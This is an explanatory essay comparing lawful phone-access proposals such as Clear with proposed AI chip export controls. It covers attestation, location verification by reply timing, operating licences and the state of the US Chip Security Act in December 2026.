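Savage's 2018 paper, *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk*, describes a mechanism meant to make access slow and conspicuous. The phone copies the owner's passcode into a component that its ordinary software can write to but not read. Police must hold the phone for an extended period before the mechanism will work, which rules out a quick search while the owner is in another room. The maker must then authorise access to that particular phone, and the phone notifies its owner of the attempt when it starts up.

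The design has no master key that decrypts every phone's passcode, but the maker still has to guard the means of authorising access, so a corrupt employee or a successful hacker would remain a danger. Savage outlined ways to resist Tromer's attack but did not combine them into a full protocol, and he presented the work as preliminary.

*Judge, Jury & Encryptioner* takes the decision to unlock away from the maker. Each phone secretly chooses a random group of other people's phones as its "delegates". When police seize the phone, it produces a random number and an encrypted list of those delegates. A group of "custodians", which might include courts, universities and civil rights organisations, must cooperate to decrypt the list. Police must then find enough of the delegate phones in person and get each one to sign the number. The seized phone unlocks when it receives the signatures.

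Someone who stole the custodians' keys would learn which phones to look for but would still have to reach them. The scheme deliberately requires tracking down strangers, to make mass searches impractical and hard to hide. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler acknowledge that it would not protect people if police secretly coerced all the custodians or routinely silenced the delegates' owners. It also assumes a secure processor without vulnerabilities, which Green said Clear lacked. The two designers oppose laws mandating access and say they published the scheme to encourage discussion.

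In 2018 Charles Wright and Varia proposed weakening the key to each encrypted message just enough that a government could recover it at great expense. They estimated that this would cost hundreds of millions to billions of dollars up front, then $1,000 to $1 million per message. The price would keep out most criminals, but the scheme cannot check whether the government has a warrant.

Green designed an access system with Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer, which they presented at the Eurocrypt conference in 2021. Monteiro explains that police would need a judge's authorisation and would have to publish information about the search in a public ledger. The ledger would then return a proof of publication, which they would need to decrypt the message. A judge and police officers acting together could still abuse the system, but they would leave a public record. *Harm reduction for cryptographic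 backdoors* (2021) also relies on a public log. Each entry covers one device, and a board checks the entry against a warrant.

Public records address unnoticed misuse more directly than bricking does. The Cato commentary had anticipated that an attacker would probably respond by trying to forge the proof that a search had been logged, because decryption does not itself require a public record. Monteiro reports that researchers with a range of views on access, including people who design these systems, agree that none is ready for use on billions of phones.

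### What became of Clear

As far as is known, no phone maker has adopted Clear and no legislature has required it. Pfefferkorn had warned that officials would present it as the answer whatever Ozzie said, and in 2019 the US attorney general cited it in a speech defending exceptional access.

Governments have since pursued access by other means. Britain ordered Apple to disable an option that encrypts iCloud data so that Apple cannot read it. Apple withdrew the option in Britain and challenged the order. The European Union considered requiring services to scan messages on users' devices for child abuse material, then dropped that requirement from the proposal. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a state could not require providers to keep the ability to decrypt messages. The court based its ruling on the danger to all users, and one commentator thought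 this left room for a technology that did not weaken everyone's security.

Monteiro argues that opponents of access have left the same opening by resting their case almost entirely on security. If security were all that mattered, a government could compensate for a slightly riskier system by allowing phone searches only for serious crimes, and opponents would have no reason to object. Some of them also accept police hacking, although hacking tools endanger other people too. Thieves appear to have stolen the source code of the GrayKey unlocking device in 2018, and they demanded two bitcoin from its maker. Monteiro does not try to supply a fuller idea of privacy, but thinks it would have to explain why it matters that an access system is imposed on everyone, including people not suspected of anything.

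Ozzie had hoped Clear would move the argument on to policy, but it did not, because its critics could reject it on security grounds alone. If a design met those objections, the critics would have to decide whether they opposed exceptional access for any other reason.

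## What carries over to controls in AI chips

No law has ever required Clear, but the US Congress is close to requiring companies to keep track of the AI chips they export. The United States restricts sales of the most powerful chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. The CAIS Action Fund, in *The Chip Security Act*, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion to China in 2024. The fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. In a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Nvidia called known diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has.

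The main controls under discussion are attestation, location verification and operating licences. Leading AI chips already support attestation, and companies have begun to use location verification. Operating licences for AI chips are still mostly a proposal.

### Attestation

An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or state, which others check against the maker's certificates. In outline, it works like this:

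1. At the factory, the chip receives a private key of its own. The maker uses a root key to sign a certificate for the matching public key.
2. Someone who wants to check the chip later sends it a challenge, which is a new random number.
3. The chip signs the number together with a record of the software it is running.
4. The checker uses the chip's public key to verify the signature and the maker's public key to verify the certificate, then compares the software record with an approved list.

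This is the same kind of challenge and response that Ozzie had suggested to Green.

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, found many of the necessary features in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia. Google already uses such features to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Nvidia markets attestation for confidential computing, in which customers process data on someone else's machines without letting the operator read it.

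The root key signs certificates and does not decrypt data. A thief could use it to certify fake chips, and might persuade a customer to send confidential data to one. But the key would not unlock data already stored on genuine chips, whereas Clear's vendor key is meant to unlock stored data.

### Location verification

Location verification means checking where a chip is, for example by timing its replies to a server at a known place. The server sends a challenge, times how long the chip takes to sign and return it, and checks the signature.

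Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres cannot be more than half of what a signal covers in that time:

d ≤ 200 × t / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server. Indirect cable routes and network equipment add delay, so the true distance is usually much shorter, and a slow reply does not prove that anyone has moved the chip.

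Whether 1,000 km is precise enough depends on the place. A circle of that radius around Singapore does not reach China, but one around Hanoi covers much of southern China. Replies to several servers can narrow the area. Relaying the messages from elsewhere only makes a chip look farther away, which is why Tromer suggested timing as a defence against decoy phones.

Estimates of the method's precision vary. According to TechSpot, Tim Fist, a former engineer, thinks it would identify a chip's country. The CAIS Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites 20 miles at best, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. By the formula above, a server could confirm that a chip was within 50 miles only if the round trip took less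 than 0.8 milliseconds, and within 20 miles only if it took about 0.3. The two estimates in miles therefore seem to assume a server close to the data centre and very little other delay.

Some companies already track AI chips in similar ways. Alphabet, Google's parent, tracks its own to guard against theft, according to two sources cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Nvidia offers free monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, for its GPUs, the type of chip that does most AI work. The software uses server data and communication delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

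A well-funded attacker who has the hardware may be able to defeat either attestation or location verification. CNAS warned that makers do not usually design commercial versions of them to withstand such an attacker.

### Operating licences

An operating licence is a renewable signed permission for a chip to run. Without it, the chip would stop working or run with limits. The maker or a regulator would sign a licence that names one chip and gives an expiry date. A security module in the chip would check the signature, the name and the date, and let the chip run. Before the licence expired, the owner would ask for another. The issuer could refuse if, for example, the chip had been found in the wrong country or the owner would not take part in a required check.

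CNAS noted that some commercial hardware already uses licences of this kind. AI chips have some, but not all, of the parts that the CNAS design needs. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to build adequate protection against tampering, though a software update could bring a weaker version to exported chips sooner.

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who once designed chips as a physicist, has long wanted something similar. Reuters reported that he originally planned both to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting up. He now intends to introduce a licensing bill in 2027, under which a system would verify a GPU's licence before the chip could connect.

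### Where the comparison with Clear holds

The public argument about these controls has drawn on Clipper. Neither Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post opposing built-in controls, nor the CAIS Action Fund's reply mentions Clear, so the comparison in this table is an inference from how the systems work.

| | Clear | Attestation | Location verification | Operating licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
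| What the maker's key does | Decrypts a phone's unlocking secret | Certifies each chip's own key | Certifies each chip's own key | Signs permission to run |
| How often the maker uses it | For every police request | When certifying chips | When certifying chips | At every renewal |
| Whether misuse shows | Only if bricking works | Perhaps, if the maker compares certificates with its production records | Perhaps, if inspectors visit the site | Forged licences might not show, but a mass shutdown would |
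| Whether the maker can revoke it | Yes, but old wrapped keys stay exposed | Yes, but genuine chips need new certificates | Yes, but genuine chips need new certificates | Yes, if chips can accept a new key |
| Who holds the hardware | Police, or a thief | The chip's operator | The chip's operator | The chip's operator |
| What depends on one key | Up to all of a maker's phones | Every chip it certifies | Every chip it certifies | Every chip it licenses |
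| Which governments can make demands | Any country where people carry the phones | Mainly the maker's own | The exporting country, and host countries that want the data | The exporting country, and others that want a veto |

Operating licences would require the maker to use its key far more often than Clear would. If 100,000 GPUs each needed a new licence every month, the maker would sign 1.2 million licences a year, or about 3,300 a day, whereas the corrected FBI figures implied four to eight Clear requests per working day. Issuing year-long licences would reduce the number of signatures, but a smuggled chip might then run for most of a year before its licence expired.

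Frequent use of the maker's keys would still be less dangerous than in Clear. The maker could keep its most important key in a vault and use it only to certify a working key, which would sign the daily licences. If someone stole the working key, the maker could replace it, and chips that received the change would then reject licences forged with the stolen key. Replacing a stolen vendor key in Clear would be a less complete remedy. Licence renewals could also be largely automatic, whereas Clear needs a lawyer to judge every request.

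A stolen licence key would mainly help smugglers, who could use it to keep their chips running. It would not let a thief switch off other people's chips unless those chips also accepted signed shutdown orders. Without such orders, an attacker would have to block licence renewals to cause a shutdown, and a long outage at the chipmaker could have the same effect by accident. Licences could be worse than Clear in this respect, because an interruption in renewals could stop whole data centres remotely, while a thief with Clear's key would normally still need to get hold of each phone.

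Green's objection that Ozzie had not shown how to build an unbreakable lock applies almost unchanged to AI chips. Clear's lock had to withstand a thief or the police for as long as they had the phone. An AI chip's operator may have the chip for years, and may be the smuggler. CNAS accepted that the security needed hardening, and suggested tamper-evident casings where inspectors could visit. This is more realistic for chips in large data centres than for phones.

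Failure would harm different people, however. A smuggler who defeats a licence can keep using a forbidden chip, but this doesn't expose anyone else's data. With Clear, if a thief defeats bricking, the owners of millions of phones may never learn that the maker has lost the key to them. A lock too weak for Clear might therefore still be worth putting on an AI chip, as long as governments did not rely on it alone.

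Fewer governments could impose a chip control. CNAS pointed out that a small number of allied countries contain the whole supply chain for the most advanced chips. But other countries would still have to decide whether to buy chips that a foreign government could disable, and some might demand a say over renewals. Bellovin raised a similar doubt about Clear.

### The argument over kill switches

Nvidia wrote in an August 2025 post that its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and that building them in would be a gift to hackers. It said that CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars use its products, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) covered the post on 7 August.

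The warning about a single point of failure applies to operating licences, since many chips would depend on one renewal system. The examples of cars and hospital machines are less persuasive, because CNAS proposed licences mainly for specialised data-centre chips, not for the processors in those machines.

Nvidia also cited Clipper as a warning, writing that researchers had found flaws that might let malicious parties tamper with it. But Blaze's attack only let users avoid the escrow, so it is better evidence that owners of AI chips might evade a control than that hackers might seize it.

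The CAIS Action Fund replied that the Chip Security Act does not require the things Nvidia opposes. A system for timing a chip's replies could come in a software update, and it could not read the chip's work or stop it from running. The fund gave three reasons why Clipper was a poor comparison: tracking needs no new hardware, it gives nobody access to data, and companies would run it openly. The point about data is the most important, and it also separates tracking from Clear.

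The fund overstated two points in its reply. It wrote that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quoted only rules out reading the Act as requiring them. The clause would not stop a company from building one or Congress from requiring one later, as Foster hopes to do. The fund also reassured owners that they would control the tracking software. That protects honest owners, but the Act is aimed at dishonest ones, who would want to switch the software off or alter it. A chip that stopped responding would at least give investigators a reason to visit.

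Nvidia has since moved towards tracking its chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence software for "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. Customers would use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. It already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no date for the requirement. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) adds that the software is open source and checks cryptographically that a GPU is intact.

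This is consistent with Nvidia's preference for open software over hardware controls. But Nvidia's 2025 post defended phone-tracking features on the grounds that they were optional and under the user's control, whereas Fleet Intelligence will be mandatory for these customers.

### Whether tracking is feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In November, Foster told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up in private, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." He said they never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it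 to confirm his account.

The dispute over Clear involved three claims: that a safe system is possible, that a particular design is safe, and that the law should require it now. Foster's account supports a version of the first claim, that Nvidia could build a tracking system, but it doesn't show that any design would work against determined smugglers. He also did not ask why Nvidia wasn't already using one voluntarily.

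The trade group's statement hardly contradicts him, because something "potentially infeasible" may still be feasible. Its stronger criticism is "untested", which concerns whether a particular design works and resembles Bellovin's complaint that Clear lacked assurance. The group used both points to oppose a legal requirement, but doubts about today's designs do not show that Congress should never impose one.

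There is better evidence of feasibility than a private remark. Reuters reported that independent experts agreed with Foster that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and the CAIS Action Fund says that working prototypes exist on Nvidia's H100. The fund also quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", although MIT Technology Review reported that Nvidia had never publicly confirmed that the technology for the Act existed. The spread of Fleet Intelligence mostly settles whether this is feasible for customers who cooperate, but it is much weaker evidence for customers who don't.

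Trade associations have asked for proof at "global deployment scale" before any requirement takes effect. The CAIS Action Fund reasonably calls this a Catch-22, since the associations oppose the deployment that would supply the proof. Clear's critics wanted a complete design that outsiders could examine, which is a much lower bar. CNAS suggested a way to meet it, with a gradual rollout, teams paid to attack the system and a public prize for finding flaws.

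### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

Eight members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. It would have made companies such as Nvidia include technology to verify a chip's location before exporting it, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It would let the Commerce Department choose among software, hardware and physical measures, including periodic inspections, according to the text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement.

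The committee's text also calls only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the Act becomes law. That wording answers much of the trade group's objection but leaves room for a weak rule. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that "periodic" inspections need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler might have time to move the chips back. Timing a chip's replies would be harder to evade. According to Bot Mutiny's account of CSET's research, it would also be the most cost-effective choice.

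Support in Congress for export limits grew in November, after reports about Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson describing a "developing consensus" on limiting exports. Republicans wanted to attach new limits to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

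On 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed including a group of chip bills in the defense bill, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, identifies three bills: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. Faisal writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to add them and that Scott's was the last approval needed. The same day, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

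The Chip Security Act was not yet law on 4 December, and congressional leaders had not released the text of the defence bill. It was therefore unclear which tracking methods the final version would allow and whether it would keep the clause on kill switches.
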